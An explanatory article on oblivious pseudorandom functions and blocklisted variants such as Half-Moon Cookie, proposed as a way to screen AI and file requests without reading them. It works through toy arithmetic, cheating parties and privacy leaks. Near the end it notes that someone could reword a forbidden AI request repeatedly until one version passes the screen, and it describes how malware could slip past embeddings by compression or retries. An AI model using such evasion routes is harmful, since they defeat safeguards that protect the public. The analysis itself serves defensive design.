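# Screening AI Requests Without Reading Them: Oblivious Evaluation with a Blocklist

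## What is an oblivious pseudorandom function, and why can its server not choose which inputs to refuse?

A company that runs a large AI model (a provider) may refuse requests for help with culturing a dangerous pathogen or writing malware. To do so, it must first recognise them, which today usually means that its own software reads the text. Most requests are harmless, but many contain private material, such as a medical history, a draft contract or unreleased code. The people who send these would rather the provider did not read them, but the obvious way to show that a request is harmless is to reveal it. Cryptographers have long had tools for computing on an input that one of the parties never sees. The oblivious pseudorandom function is one of the simplest, and in 2025 cryptographers proposed a version whose server can refuse inputs on a blocklist. The server in the ordinary version cannot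 do this, as a few lines of arithmetic show.

A pseudorandom function F takes a secret key *k* and an input *x* and returns a value F(*k*, *x*). Anyone who holds the key can compute the value quickly, but to anyone else the values look random. More precisely, suppose a tester submits inputs and receives answers either from F under a randomly chosen key or from a function drawn at random from all those with the same possible inputs and outputs. F is pseudorandom if no tester with realistic computing power can distinguish the two cases noticeably better than by guessing. The same input under the same key always gives the same value, so the value serves as a label that only the keyholder can issue. Similar inputs get unrelated labels, so the value for "apple" doesn't help predict the value for "apples".

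An oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF) is a protocol that splits this computation between a client, which holds the input *x*, and a server, which holds the key *k*. At the end, the client has learned F(*k*, *x*) but not *k*, and the server has learned neither *x* nor F(*k*, *x*). *SoK* (Casacuberta, Hesse and Lehmann, 2022), a survey of fifteen years of work on OPRFs, sorts the known constructions into four families. *RFC 9497* (Davidson, Faz-Hernandez and colleagues) specifies the family built on Diffie-Hellman arithmetic for use on the internet.

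### The protocol in three steps

The arithmetic takes place in a group, a set of elements closed under an operation that can always be undone. For example, the eleven numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 13, 16 and 18 form a group under multiplication if we keep only the remainder on division by 23, because the product of any two of them is again one of the eleven. Any of them raised to the power 11 gives 1, so adding a multiple of 11 to an exponent doesn't change the result. Since 11 is prime, every exponent from 1 to 10 has an inverse, an exponent that undoes it.

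Suppose the server's key is 5.

1. **Blind.** The client hashes its input to an element *h* of the group, picks a random exponent *r* and sends *h*ʳ. Say the input hashes to 4 and the exponent is 3. Then 4³ = 64, which leaves 18 on division by 23, and the client sends 18.
2. **Evaluate.** The server raises what it received to the power of its key. 18² leaves 2, so 18⁴ leaves 4, and 18⁵ leaves the same remainder as 4 × 18 = 72, which is 3. The server returns 3.
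3. **Unblind.** The client raises the reply to the inverse of its own exponent. The inverse of 3 modulo 11 is 4, since 3 × 4 = 12 leaves 1. So the client computes 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12.

The client now holds 12, which is also the remainder when 4⁵ = 1024 is divided by the modulus. It has obtained the value of its hashed input under the key without ever having the key. This works because exponents can be multiplied in any order, so blinding with *r*, applying *k* and then removing *r* gives the same result as applying *k* alone.

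In real deployments, the client also hashes the unblinded element together with the original input and uses the result as its output. Tyagi, Celi and colleagues call this two-hash form the de facto standard in *A Fast and Simple Partially Oblivious PRF, with Applications*. *OrionLink* (2026), a design for single sign-on, uses the same blind, evaluate and unblind steps. Real groups are also far larger than the one in the toy example, where a client could find the key by trying ten exponents. One of the groups in RFC 9497 has about 2²⁵² elements. Recovering an exponent there is the discrete logarithm problem, which no known method solves fast enough on ordinary computers.

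The function's algebraic structure helps protect the server's key. *Minicrypt PRFs Do Not Admit Black-Box Oblivious Evaluations* (Barnum, Hajiabadi and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the server brings its own key and the underlying function uses only an idealised hash, every run of an OPRF protocol leaks something about the key, until a client with enough queries can in effect recover it. To avoid the leak, a designer needs either a function with public-key structure, as here, or a general method for computing any function in secret, which is less efficient.

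### One message, ten possible inputs

Look at the exchange from the server's side. All it received was the number 18. Suppose a different client had an input that hashes to 9 and had drawn the exponent 10. Since 9 × 18 = 162 leaves 1, and 9¹¹ also leaves 1, 9¹⁰ must leave 18. This client sends the same message, gets the same reply, 3, and unblinds it with its own exponent (10 is its own inverse modulo 11) to reach 8, which is the correct value, 9⁵. The same holds for every element except 1:

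| Input hashes to | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent that makes the message 18 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Client's result from the reply 3 | 9 | 13 | 12 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 18 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

Each exponent from 1 to 10 appears once in the middle row. The client draws its exponent uniformly, so the message 18 has a probability of one in ten whatever the input was, and the server has no reason to favour any column. The same is true in the large groups, because in a group of prime order every element other than the identity (here, 1) generates all the rest. Davidson and colleagues call this property "unconditional input secrecy", meaning that even a server with unlimited computing power would learn nothing about the input from the exchange. The server's key, by contrast, is protected by the difficulty of a computation.

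The server cannot refuse only the inputs on its list because, by the same counting, its view has the same distribution for listed and unlisted inputs. Any rule it applies to the message will therefore refuse both equally often. If the toy server never answers 18, it blocks one attempt in ten for each of the ten possible elements, and a refused client draws another exponent and tries again.

The server can still refuse a request for reasons unrelated to the input, such as an untrusted account or too many queries from one client. RFC 9497 recommends limiting queries because the best known attacks let a client that makes *Q* queries reduce the key's security by log₂(*Q*)/2 bits. About a trillion queries (2⁴⁰) would therefore lower a 128-bit security level to 108 bits. The specification also requires both sides to reject the identity element, the 1 of the toy group, when it arrives as a message.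 This check catches malformed messages and does not depend on the wording of the request.

*Opal*, Kaminow's student project on limiting how many stored files a user can unlock, notes that an OPRF alone cannot impose restrictions on users, because their inputs are hidden from the server. Kaminow therefore had the user attach a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement about the hidden input is true and reveals nothing else. This works when both sides know the rule, but *Half-Moon Cookie* (Zhang, Chakraborti and Reiter, 2026), a design for checking files against a private blocklist, points out that zero-knowledge enforcement needs the policy to be public. A client can hardly prove that its input is missing from a list it is not allowed to read.

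A milder remedy is to hide only part of the input. In the partially oblivious variant that Tyagi and colleagues built, the input has a private part and a public tag. The server can refuse a request based on the tag, for instance because it is for an expired period, but not based on the private part, which it still can't see.

### Passwords and lists

Designers have worked within this limit in two everyday uses, the first of which is logging in. *RFC 9807*, by Bourdrez, Krawczyk and colleagues, specifies OPAQUE, a protocol in which the client's password is the input to an OPRF and the client derives its login keys from the output. The server never receives the password, even at registration, so it cannot accidentally log the password or expose it in a breach.

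The server also cannot tell whether the password is strong. Opaque's *Password Strength*, a documentation page for a software library that implements the protocol, warns developers that the server cannot enforce strength rules, so the client has to. A client that skips this check can register "123456". *Zero-Knowledge Password Policy Check from Lattices* (2018) addresses the same problem with a proof that a hidden password satisfies the server's policy, which is feasible because a password policy is not secret. Leaving the check to the client would be worse for an AI provider, because a weak password mainly endangers the person who chose it, while a misuse check is meant to stop the same people who would skip it.

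The other use is comparing sets privately, where *Multi-Party Private Set Operations from Predicative Zero-Sharing* (2025) describes the OPRF as a central primitive. For example, Tyagi and colleagues explain how services warn people about stolen passwords. The service holds billions of leaked username and password pairs. The client sends a shortened hash of its username, which picks out a small bucket of candidates, and then uses the OPRF to get the keyed value of its own pair. The service also sends the keyed values of every pair in the bucket. If the client's value is among them, the password has leaked.

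This protocol compares a hidden input with the server's list, as a screening service would need to, but only the client learns whether there was a match. The server therefore serves the owner of a leaked password exactly as it serves everyone else. That suits a warning service, but a screening service would have to rely on people with forbidden requests to report themselves.

### Parties that cheat, and heavier tools

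Whether a client would report itself depends on how honest we assume it is. Cryptographers usually assume that a party is either semi-honest, meaning it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees, or malicious, meaning it may depart from the protocol in any way.

In the breach-warning service, nothing ties the shortened username hash to the blinded message, so a malicious client can name one bucket and query a username that belongs in another. Tyagi and colleagues were unsure whether this matters much in practice. It would clearly matter for screening, because a client could submit a cooking question for the check and send something else to the model. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a central difficulty in their setting, where a sender could submit for checking a fingerprint that does not belong to the file it means to send.

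If a malicious server uses a different key for each client, and clients later show their OPRF outputs to someone, the server can recognise which output came from which session. The verifiable variant in RFC 9497 prevents this by having the server publish a commitment to its key and prove, with each reply, that it used that key. Even then, "the server learns nothing" can mean different things. *Game Changer* (Friedrichs, Lehmann and Özbay, 2025) arranges the privacy definitions for OPRFs into a hierarchy and finds that the standard Diffie-Hellman constructions don't meet the strongest one. The counting argument still holds because it concerns a single message and the input behind it, but privacy claims should specify which definition they meet and against whom. Security against malicious parties is also hard to add. *A Maliciously-Secure Post-Quantum OPRF from Crypto Dark Matter* (Aranha,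 van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026) needed new techniques to achieve it for a type of OPRF that had previously been secure only against semi-honest parties.

A server needs more than a plain OPRF to act on the content of a hidden input, and three tools come up repeatedly.

A garbled circuit lets two parties compute a function of their secret inputs and reveal only the result. One party encrypts the function as a network of logic gates, and the other works through it without seeing the values inside. This method can compute almost any function, including a comparison with a secret list, but the work grows with the number of gates.

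Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, so a client can send an encrypted input and get back an encrypted answer. It is much slower than ordinary computation, and usually only the client can decrypt the answer, so the server cannot use it to decide whether to refuse the request.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a machine whose memory the machine's operator should be unable to read. It provides attestation, a hardware-signed statement identifying the code running inside, so a user can check the code before sending it anything.

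The screening server is the party that holds the blocklist and can refuse requests. It may be the provider or a separate organisation. Private screening is worth having only if the server learns nothing about allowed inputs and a client, even a malicious one, gets no service for disallowed inputs. A plain OPRF provides only the first of these guarantees. A provider that reads every request can refuse whatever it recognises, but its honest users then have no privacy from the screening.

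## How can a server refuse an input it never sees?

To refuse some inputs and serve others, a server must at least learn whether each input is on its blocklist. In *Blocklisted Oblivious Pseudorandom Functions* (July 2025), Xinyuan Zhang, Anrin Chakraborti and Michael Reiter defined an OPRF in which the server supplies a list of forbidden inputs as well as its key. The client gets the keyed value of its input only if the input is neither on the list nor close to an entry. The server doesn't see the inputs it accepts, and it keeps the list hidden from the client.

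The first of two proposed uses is to ban weak passwords in OPAQUE, where otherwise only the client can check their strength. *Reverse Online Guessing Attacks on PAKE Protocols* (2026) describes how the client encrypts a pair of keys with the password hash it gets from the OPRF. If the server can stop the OPRF on a banned password, the client has no hash to encrypt its keys with, and the registration fails. Matching by closeness also helps, because someone who can't have "password" may well try "passw0rd". IETF's *OPAQUE* (2023), an earlier draft of the standard, lets applications slow an attacker's guessing by hashing repeatedly, but that does little to protect a password the attacker tries first.

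The second use is to authenticate programs. A sender can get the keyed value for its program only if the program is unlike known malware, so the value is evidence that the program passed the screening.

Such evidence goes out of date, however. A program that passes on Monday still has its value on Tuesday, when analysts may have learned that it is malware. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It also arises when the content itself changes. For example, an attacker may replace the harmless file behind a link with ransomware after a scanner checks it but before anyone clicks.

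*Half-Moon Cookie* (Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) moved the evidence of a successful check to the server. After an input passes, the server stores a token, a value that hides the input and matches no other input. Anyone who later receives the file can ask the server whether a matching token is still stored. Whenever the blocklist changes, the server deletes its tokens, and files have to pass the full check again.

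The protocol therefore has three parties: a sender, a recipient and the server. The sender runs the explicit check, a slow private comparison of its file with the whole blocklist. Just before opening the file, each recipient runs the implicit check, a fast private confirmation that the file passed earlier. A sender who emails an attachment to a thousand people would run the explicit check once, at a convenient time, and each recipient would run only the fast check.

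### What counts as blocked

A list of exact files would be easy to evade, since changing one byte makes a new file. The server therefore compares embeddings, lists of numbers or bits computed so that similar inputs get nearby values. Let *z* be the embedding of the client's input, *L* the server's list of embeddings, *d* a measure of distance and *T* a threshold. Then

blocked(*z*) is true if some entry *l* in *L* has *d*(*z*, *l*) ≤ *T*.

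One blocklist entry can cover many bad files. Zhang and colleagues grouped the embeddings of 16.4 million malware samples into clusters. The list then needs only one entry per cluster, provided the threshold is wide enough to include the cluster's members.

Their implementation measures Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings of bits differ. Suppose embeddings have 8 bits, the list holds 10110010 and 01001110, and the threshold is 2. Three clients' inputs would fare like this:

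| Client's embedding | Positions that differ from 10110010 | Positions that differ from 01001110 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10100110 | 2 | 4 | Refused |
| 11100011 | 3 | 5 | Passes |
| 01001111 | 7 | 1 | Refused |

The second input passes by a single bit, so raising the threshold to 3 would make the server refuse it too, along with many others. With a threshold of 2, each entry rules out itself, the 8 strings that differ from it in one position, and the 28 that differ in two. The two entries together rule out 74 of the 256 possible embeddings, or 29%. With a threshold of 3, they rule out 166, or 65%.

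Longer embeddings leave much more room to set a threshold. TLSH, the fuzzy hash that Zhang and colleagues chose, produces 35 bytes (280 bits). Two random strings of that length differ in about 140 positions and almost never in fewer than 90, so a threshold well below 90 would rarely catch a random string. But real files aren't random. Two harmless installers built with the same tool share a lot of code, and a harmless installer may also share a lot with an infected one.

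Two rates describe how well the embedding, list and threshold work together. The true reject rate is the lowest probability of refusal among all the inputs that the server ought to block. The false reject rate is the highest probability of refusal among all the inputs that ought to pass. In symbols, with *B* for the set of inputs that ought to be blocked and *f* for the embedding function with a random key *k*:

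- true reject rate = the minimum, over *w* in *B*, of Pr[blocked(*f*(*k*, *w*))]
- false reject rate = the maximum, over *w* outside *B*, of Pr[blocked(*f*(*k*, *w*))]

Both rates are probabilities over the random choice of key, because users choose their inputs and an attacker will not choose at random. Each rate is therefore measured on the worst possible input. If one harmless program is so close to a piece of malware that the server refuses it under every key, the false reject rate is 100%, even if everyone else's files pass. A vendor's figure for how often ordinary files fail would instead be an average over files, which is usually lower.

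### Embed-and-Map

Someone has to compute the file's embedding. The server can't, because it would need to see the file. The client can't be trusted to do it alone, because a malicious client could submit the embedding of some other file, or keep altering a forbidden file on its own machine until the embedding fell outside the blocked region.

The first stage of the explicit check, which Zhang and colleagues call Embed-and-Map, therefore uses a garbled circuit. The server prepares the circuit with a secret embedding key inside, and the client runs it on its file without learning the key or revealing the file to the server. The server draws a new key for every explicit check and has to embed its list under that key, because distances are meaningful only between embeddings made with the same key.

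A garbled circuit normally works only once, and its size grows with the file. But fuzzy hashes repeat the same operations along a file, so Zhang and colleagues put those operations into a reusable circuit that the client can run on one segment after another. This circuit hides the server's key bits with XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ. Flipping an input of an XOR gate changes its table of outputs in the same way as flipping its output, so a client that sees the changed table can't tell which was flipped and can't work out the key bit. Some other gates would reveal the bit, so the designers surround them with extra XOR gates. Operations that still don't fit in the reusable circuit go into an ordinary one-time circuit, which limits the client to one complete embedding per session.

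The client doesn't get the embedding in the clear even then. The circuit writes it as a vector of numbers in a finite field, where addition, multiplication and division all work as usual, and masks each number *v* by computing

*a* × *v* + *b*,

where *a* and *b* are secrets of the server and *a* is not zero. Each position in the vector has its own pair of secrets.

The whole numbers from 0 to 22 form a small field of this kind when every result is replaced by its remainder on division by 23. Suppose one number in the client's vector is 7 and the server's secrets for that position are 5 and 9. Then 5 × 7 + 9 = 44, and the client receives the remainder, 21. The client can't learn anything about the 7 from this result, because whatever the original number was, each of the 22 possible multipliers has exactly one matching addend that produces 21.

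The mask also makes the number hard to change in a useful way. If the client wants the server to unmask an 8 instead of a 7, it must send the remainder of 5 × 8 + 9 = 49, which is 3. To get from 21 to 3, it has to add the secret multiplier, 5, which it has one chance in 22 of guessing. In the 128-bit field that Zhang and colleagues used, the chance is about one in 2¹²⁸, and it shrinks further if the client needs to change several numbers.

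The server must never use a mask twice. If a client knew that the same secrets turned 7 into 21 and 8 into 3, it could subtract one result from the other to find the multiplier. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Fuzzy PSI from Symmetric Primitives with Exact Logarithmic Dependence on Distance Threshold*, report a similar mistake in an earlier protocol for private approximate matching, which added the same random mask to several related values and leaked information about one party's input.

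Along with the masked embedding, the circuit gives the client a second masked vector for use in the token. This second vector contains *s* × *h*, where *s* is the server's random secret and *h* is a cryptographic hash of the file, its embedding, the embedding key and a random value *m* that the client chose. The server gets no output from this stage.

### Test-and-Commit

In the second stage, the client feeds the masked vectors back into a joint computation, where the server compares the embedding with its list. The server must determine whether any entry is close without learning the embedding of a file that passes. Zhang and colleagues adapted a method by Chakraborti, Fanti and Reiter that counts matching bits using polynomial algebra.

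In the 8-bit example, there are 16 combinations of position and bit value, and the parties assign a different field element to each. An embedding has eight of these elements, one for each position, and the parties represent it by the polynomial with those elements as its roots. If two embeddings agree in six positions, their polynomials share six roots, so a threshold of 2 means the server should refuse when at least six roots are shared. (The paper's distance measure counts the roots that aren't shared. Each position that differs leaves one such root in each polynomial, so a Hamming threshold of 2 becomes *T* = 4.) The vector that the circuit masked contains the values of the embedding's polynomial at a fixed set of points.

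For each entry on the list, the client picks a random polynomial *r* and the server picks a random polynomial *r*′. If *e* is the client's polynomial and *g* is the one for the entry, a cryptographic subprotocol gives the server the values of

*r*′ × *e* + *r* × *g*.

A root that *e* and *g* share is also a root of this sum, because both terms are zero there. The random factors scramble the rest of the sum. In the 8-bit case the sum has degree 16, so the server would need 17 values to determine it fully. The protocol gives it fewer, but enough to recover the shared roots if there are enough of them. Otherwise the values look random, and the server can't even tell how far away the client's embedding was.

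The mask comes off during this computation. The client puts in the masked number *a* × *v* + *b*, and the server multiplies its own number *l* by *a* before putting it in. The server then receives

*r*′ × (*a* × *v* + *b*) + *r* × *a* × *l* = *a* × (*r*′ × *v* + *r* × *l*) + *r*′ × *b*.

It knows *a*, *b* and *r*′, so it subtracts the last term and divides by *a* to get the blended value it needs, without ever holding *v* by itself.

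The server repeats the comparison for every entry. If one of them is close enough, it stops, creates no token and learns which entry matched. If none is, the two parties go on to compute the token,

*γ* = *v* + *s* × *h*,

for each position in the vector. The server receives only this sum. It stores the sum with the embedding key, its secret *s* and a reference number, and throws away the mask. The client learns that it passed and gets the reference number.

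The token includes two random values, one to protect each side. The client's *m* prevents the server from choosing a file, computing the token it would produce and checking for a match, while the server's *s* prevents the client from working out what a valid token looks like.

### The implicit check

The sender gives the recipient the file, *m* and the reference number. The recipient sends the number to the server, which looks up the record and replies with the embedding key. The recipient can then compute *v* and *h* on its own machine from the file. The recipient needs no garbled circuit because it wants to know whether the file is safe and so has no reason to cheat.

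The recipient and the server then use oblivious linear evaluation, a protocol in which one party holds a straight line and the other learns its height at a single point of its choice. Here the recipient's line has slope *h* and height *v* at zero, and the server's point is *s*. Suppose they work modulo 23, with *v* = 7, *h* = 11 and *s* = 4. The server learns 7 + 4 × 11 = 51, which is 5 modulo 23. If the stored token is also 5, the server answers yes. The server can't work out *v* or *h*, because one point doesn't determine a line. The recipient learns only the answer.

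The server does the same amount of work however long the blocklist is, since it looks up one record and compares one vector. The sender can therefore do the slow part ahead of time while each recipient still checks the current list. Public blocklists change every few minutes, hours or days, according to Zhang and colleagues, so a token may remain valid long enough to serve many recipients. A file can still be found to be malicious just after the check, and no blocklist contains undiscovered malware.

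### Why switching the input fails

A malicious sender's simplest trick is to run the explicit check on a harmless program and send a forbidden one. In the toy field, the server holds the token 5. The recipient embeds the program it received and gets, say, *v* = 12 and *h* = 3. The server computes 12 + 4 × 3 = 24, which reduces to 1 in the field, and answers no.

The sender could look for a forbidden program with the same embedding as the harmless one. After the explicit check, it can get the embedding key through the implicit check, and Zhang and colleagues accept that it could then find such a program by searching. A token made from the embedding alone would be valid for every file with that embedding, so the token also contains a hash of the entire file. Two programs with the same embedding still have different hashes, and finding two inputs with the same hash is infeasible if the cryptographic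 hash function is good.

A subtler trick is to tamper between the two stages. The sender runs Embed-and-Map on the forbidden program, then changes the masked embedding before returning it, so that the server compares something else with the list. This may well get past the comparison, because an altered vector probably unmasks to something unlike any entry. But the altered value also goes into the token. If the sender changes its masked 21 to 22, the server's side of the computation unmasks it as (22 − 9) ÷ 5, which is 21 in this field, instead of 7. The token becomes 21 + 4 × 11 = 65, which reduces to 19. The sender's token therefore doesn't fit the forbidden program, and when the recipient later runs the implicit check on that program, the server gets 5, compares it with 19 and answers no.

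It could try to repair the token by making an opposite change to the second masked vector. To make the two changes cancel, it would have to guess how the multipliers of the two masks relate, because the server drew them independently. Its chance of guessing correctly is again one in 22 in the toy field and practically zero in the real one.

Zhang and colleagues combine these cases into a bound. The probability that a malicious sender gets a blocklisted file through one session is at most

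false accept rate + 2|F| ÷ |K| + (*q* + 1) ÷ |F|^θ,

where the false accept rate is one minus the true reject rate, |F| is the size of the field, |K| is the number of possible mask keys for one position, *q* is the number of times the sender evaluates the hash, and θ is the number of positions in the vector. There are about |F|² mask keys, so in a 128-bit field the second term is about 2⁻¹²⁷. The third is smaller still for any number of hashes a computer could perform. In practice, then, almost all of the risk lies in the first term, which depends on the embedding and the list and which no amount of cryptography can improve.

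### What the argument assumes

The proof assumes that the sender cannot find a harmful input that the embedding misses. Zhang and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the embedding key stays secret until the explicit check is over. That is a good reason to think a sender can't tailor a file to evade a particular key, but a weaker reason to think that no file evades most keys. Compressing or encrypting a malicious program changes nearly all of its bytes, so an embedding that measures byte similarity will place the result far from the original whatever the key.

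Retrying can also turn a small miss rate into a large one. Suppose a random key misses a certain malicious file 5% of the time. Each explicit check uses a new key, so a sender who submits the file 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one token, if the misses are independent. The bound above covers only a single session. The server therefore needs to limit the number of explicit checks, which Zhang and colleagues already say it must do to stop clients from discovering the list by guessing.

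Zhang and colleagues also assume that the server is semi-honest, which they consider reasonable for a company that customers pay to detect malware. They add that building blocks secure against a malicious party could also protect the client's input from a server that deviates from the protocol to learn it.

The token's arithmetic suggests that this would not be enough. The server already has one point on the recipient's line, because the token 5 is the height at *s* = 4. If it dishonestly enters 6 in the next implicit check, it learns 7 + 6 × 11 = 73, which leaves 4. Two points determine a line, so the server can solve for the slope, 11, and the starting value, 7. Doing the same for every position gives it the whole embedding of a file that passed, and it can still answer yes so that nobody notices. A maliciously secure building block forces each party to compute correctly with the numbers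 it enters, but the party can still choose which numbers to enter. The server would also have to prove that it was using the same *s* as before, much as the server in a verifiable OPRF proves that it is using its published key.

The recipient's honesty also matters, because the recipient computes *v* and *h* without supervision and decides what to do with the answer. Dishonesty does little damage when screening for malware, since a recipient who ignores a warning mostly harms itself.

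### Other ways to compare in private

Zhang and colleagues set their design beside four alternatives. The table uses their comparison, with the cost reduced to what it grows with.

| Method | Cost grows with | Secure against a malicious client | Reflects later changes to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact private set intersection | Number of forbidden items | Yes | If repeated at each use |
| Fuzzy private set intersection | Number of list entries | No | If repeated at each use |
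| One large garbled circuit | Input size and number of list entries | Yes | If repeated at each use |
| Blind signature | Number of forbidden items | Yes | No |
| Half-Moon Cookie, explicit check | Input size and number of list entries | Yes | Through the implicit check |

Private set intersection lets two parties find the items their sets share while keeping the rest secret. The exact form matches only identical items, so the server must list every forbidden item separately. In the malware example, that means millions of entries, and a trivially altered file still gets through. Programmable OPRFs, in which the server fixes the output in advance for the inputs on its list, have the same limitation.

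Fuzzy private set intersection (PSI) finds items that are close but not necessarily identical. In *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe it as a protocol between a sender and a receiver who each hold a set of points. The receiver learns which of the sender's points lie within a chosen distance of one of its own. Checking every pair would take *m* × *n* comparisons for sets of *m* and *n* points. Most protocols therefore first narrow the search to pairs that might be close, for instance by dividing space into cells, and then test only those pairs exactly.

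This saves a lot of work, but the coarse pass usually relies on assumptions about the data. When points have few coordinates, the points in a set typically only need to lie some distance apart. Dividing space into cells becomes impractical with many coordinates, since the work doubles with each one added. Protocols for that case need stronger assumptions. Zhang, Cao and colleagues require each point to have at least one coordinate in which it is more than twice the matching distance from every other point in its set. Hao and colleagues require that the regions around the points not overlap in any coordinate.

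Neither condition can hold for a list of fuzzy hashes treated as strings of bits, because each coordinate is either 0 or 1 and can't separate two entries by more than 1. These protocols were designed for other kinds of distance, and Hao and colleagues leave Hamming distance to a separate line of research. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose a matching method that works without assumptions about how the data are distributed, even though it requires the server to compare the client's file with every entry. Because the client has only one file, this takes *n* comparisons instead of *m* × *n*.

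The larger obstacle for screening is that the client may cheat. Zhang, Cao and colleagues name illegal content screening and weak password identification among the uses of fuzzy matching, but they prove their protocols secure only for semi-honest parties. A malicious client could submit the embedding of an innocent file instead, and the matching itself would not reveal the switch.

A single garbled circuit can both embed the file and compare it with the list. The client then can't tamper with the result between the two steps, because it never leaves the circuit. But the circuit must contain a comparison for every list entry, so it grows with the list. Half-Moon Cookie keeps only the embedding in a circuit and moves the comparison outside. This exposes an intermediate result to the client, which the one-time mask is meant to protect.

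After a file passes a private check, the server can use a blind signature to sign it without seeing it, and the sender attaches the signature. Recipients can verify the signature without contacting anyone, but stale evidence is again a problem, because the signature remains valid even if the file is later added to the blocklist. To learn of the change, recipients would have to ask the server, as they do in the implicit check.

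In *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023), the client uses private set intersection to check each item it encounters against an encrypted list. Only the client learns the result, as in the service that warns about stolen passwords, so any refusal is up to the client's software. That software ignores any verdict that lacks enough signatures, and it can check that the list is consistent with a public, append-only record. These measures protect users against an enforcer who quietly adds entries, and Half-Moon Cookie has no equivalent.

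## What does each side learn when an input is refused?

Half-Moon Cookie keeps a file private only if the file passes. Zhang and colleagues define privacy with a game in which the server names two files, the protocol runs on one of them at random, and the server guesses which one. They prove that the server can do almost no better than chance. But the server automatically loses if either file is close enough to the blocklist to be refused, so the proof doesn't cover refused files. For those, they accept "inevitable leakage" to the server.

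They give the reason in a footnote. When the server aborts, it can already infer that the file was close to something on its list. That is true of any server that knows it is refusing, but it excuses only a small leak, and the protocol has a larger one. Take the earlier list of two 8-bit embeddings, 10110010 and 01001110, with a threshold of 2, and a client whose embedding is 10100110:

| What the server knows | Embeddings the client might have |
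|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 256 |
| Some entry matched | 74 |
| The matching entry was 10110010 | 37 |
| The positions in which the two agree | 1 |

From an abort alone, the server learns only what the second row shows. Under the protocol's formal description, it also learns the matching entries, and the underlying comparison reveals what the last row shows. When an entry is close enough to the client's embedding, the comparison reveals the positions where the two embeddings agree, here all except the fourth and sixth. Each bit is 0 or 1, so the server can flip those two bits of its own entry to recover the client's embedding.

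Even without the file, the server can use its embedding to confirm a guess about what the file is. The server chose the embedding key, so it can embed any document under the same key and compare the results. Embeddings of images may reveal more. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* cites research showing that attackers can invert perceptual hashes, the embeddings that services use to compare pictures.

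The server can also identify whose file it refused. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can link each sender to the recipients, as email servers already do. A recipient can lose privacy because of a file someone else sent. After a list update, the recipient has to run the explicit check, and if the file is too close to a new entry, the server receives both the embedding and the recipient's account. A file that fails only the implicit check reveals much less, because the server receives a sum that hides the embedding.

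A designer could reduce the leak by using the single large garbled circuit described earlier, which could reveal only one bit to the server, pass or refuse, but would use more resources. In the toy example, a refusal would then leave the server with 74 possible embeddings instead of one. The designer would have to hide the refusal from the server to leave all 256 possible.

### Innocent requests among the refused

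When misuse is rare, most refused requests can be innocent even if the server seldom makes a mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000,000 requests arrive and 100 of them are truly disallowed. The server catches 90% of those and wrongly refuses 0.1% of the rest. It refuses 90 disallowed requests and about 1,000 innocent ones, so roughly 92% of the 1,090 exposed requests should have stayed private.

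A better catch rate would hardly change this. If the server caught all 100, about 1,000 of 1,100 exposed requests would still be innocent. The share depends mainly on the average false reject rate:

| Innocent requests wrongly refused | Innocent requests exposed | Disallowed requests exposed | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 92% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 53% |
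| 0.001% | 10 | 90 | 10% |

For even half of the exposed requests to be disallowed, the server could make only about one mistake in 11,000 innocent requests.

This is still far more private than letting the provider read everything. In the original example, almost 999,000 requests stay hidden. But some users are exposed more than others, because the harmless inputs closest to a blocklist often come from people whose work is related to its subject, such as an analyst who takes malware apart or a nurse who treats poisonings. A server may refuse such a person every week, even if it never refuses most other users.

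An ordinary user who sends 1,000 requests, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly refused, has a 63% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. The consequences may go beyond embarrassment. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* aims to keep verdicts from the company running the list, partly because a false match could have legal consequences for the person who holds the item.

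### Searching for one document

The server supplies the blocklist as an input to the protocol, and no step restricts what the list contains. A semi-honest server, which follows every step, could therefore use the screening system to search for a single document. If its list contained only the embedding of a leaked memo, everyone who submitted the memo would be refused, and the server would learn who they were.

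Maliciously secure building blocks wouldn't prevent this, because the server would still choose what to enter, and whoever writes the list decides which inputs stay private.

The client knows how many entries the list has, because it prepares one random polynomial for each. It also learns something about the threshold, which affects the length of its vectors. It could notice a list that suddenly became ten times longer or a threshold wide enough to catch almost anything, but it can't tell if the server replaces one malware entry with the memo.

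Recipients go back to the explicit check after every update to the blocklist, so a curious server could also change the list several times and test the same file against a new set of guesses each time.

### Guessing what is on the list

The client also learns one bit about the list from each explicit check, namely whether the file it submitted is too close to an entry, so the server has to limit attempts. The new embedding key in every session makes it hard to trace the edge of a blocked region one check at a time, but a client can still check any particular file.

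An attacker often needs to learn only whether an input is refused. Someone who has written 20 versions of a malicious program can submit them all and release one that passes, without learning what is on the list. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* explains that phishing operators can similarly pose as ordinary clients to find out which of their pages are listed, and calls this a universal problem for systems that fight abuse. A person who wants forbidden help from an AI model could also try one wording after another until one passes.

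With a limit of ten checks a day, a client can learn at most ten bits a day from each account. With 100 accounts that rises to as many as 1,000, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to obtain. The server must recognise its clients and count their attempts even though it can't read what they submit.

An alternative mentioned in the on-device design is to make each client solve a computational puzzle before a check. The provider doesn't need to identify the client, but a puzzle that an ordinary phone can solve quickly won't hold back an attacker with many servers. A provider could also give each account a daily supply of blindly signed passes, so that the screening server can check that a pass is valid without learning which account is using it. Whoever issues the passes would still have to identify the account.

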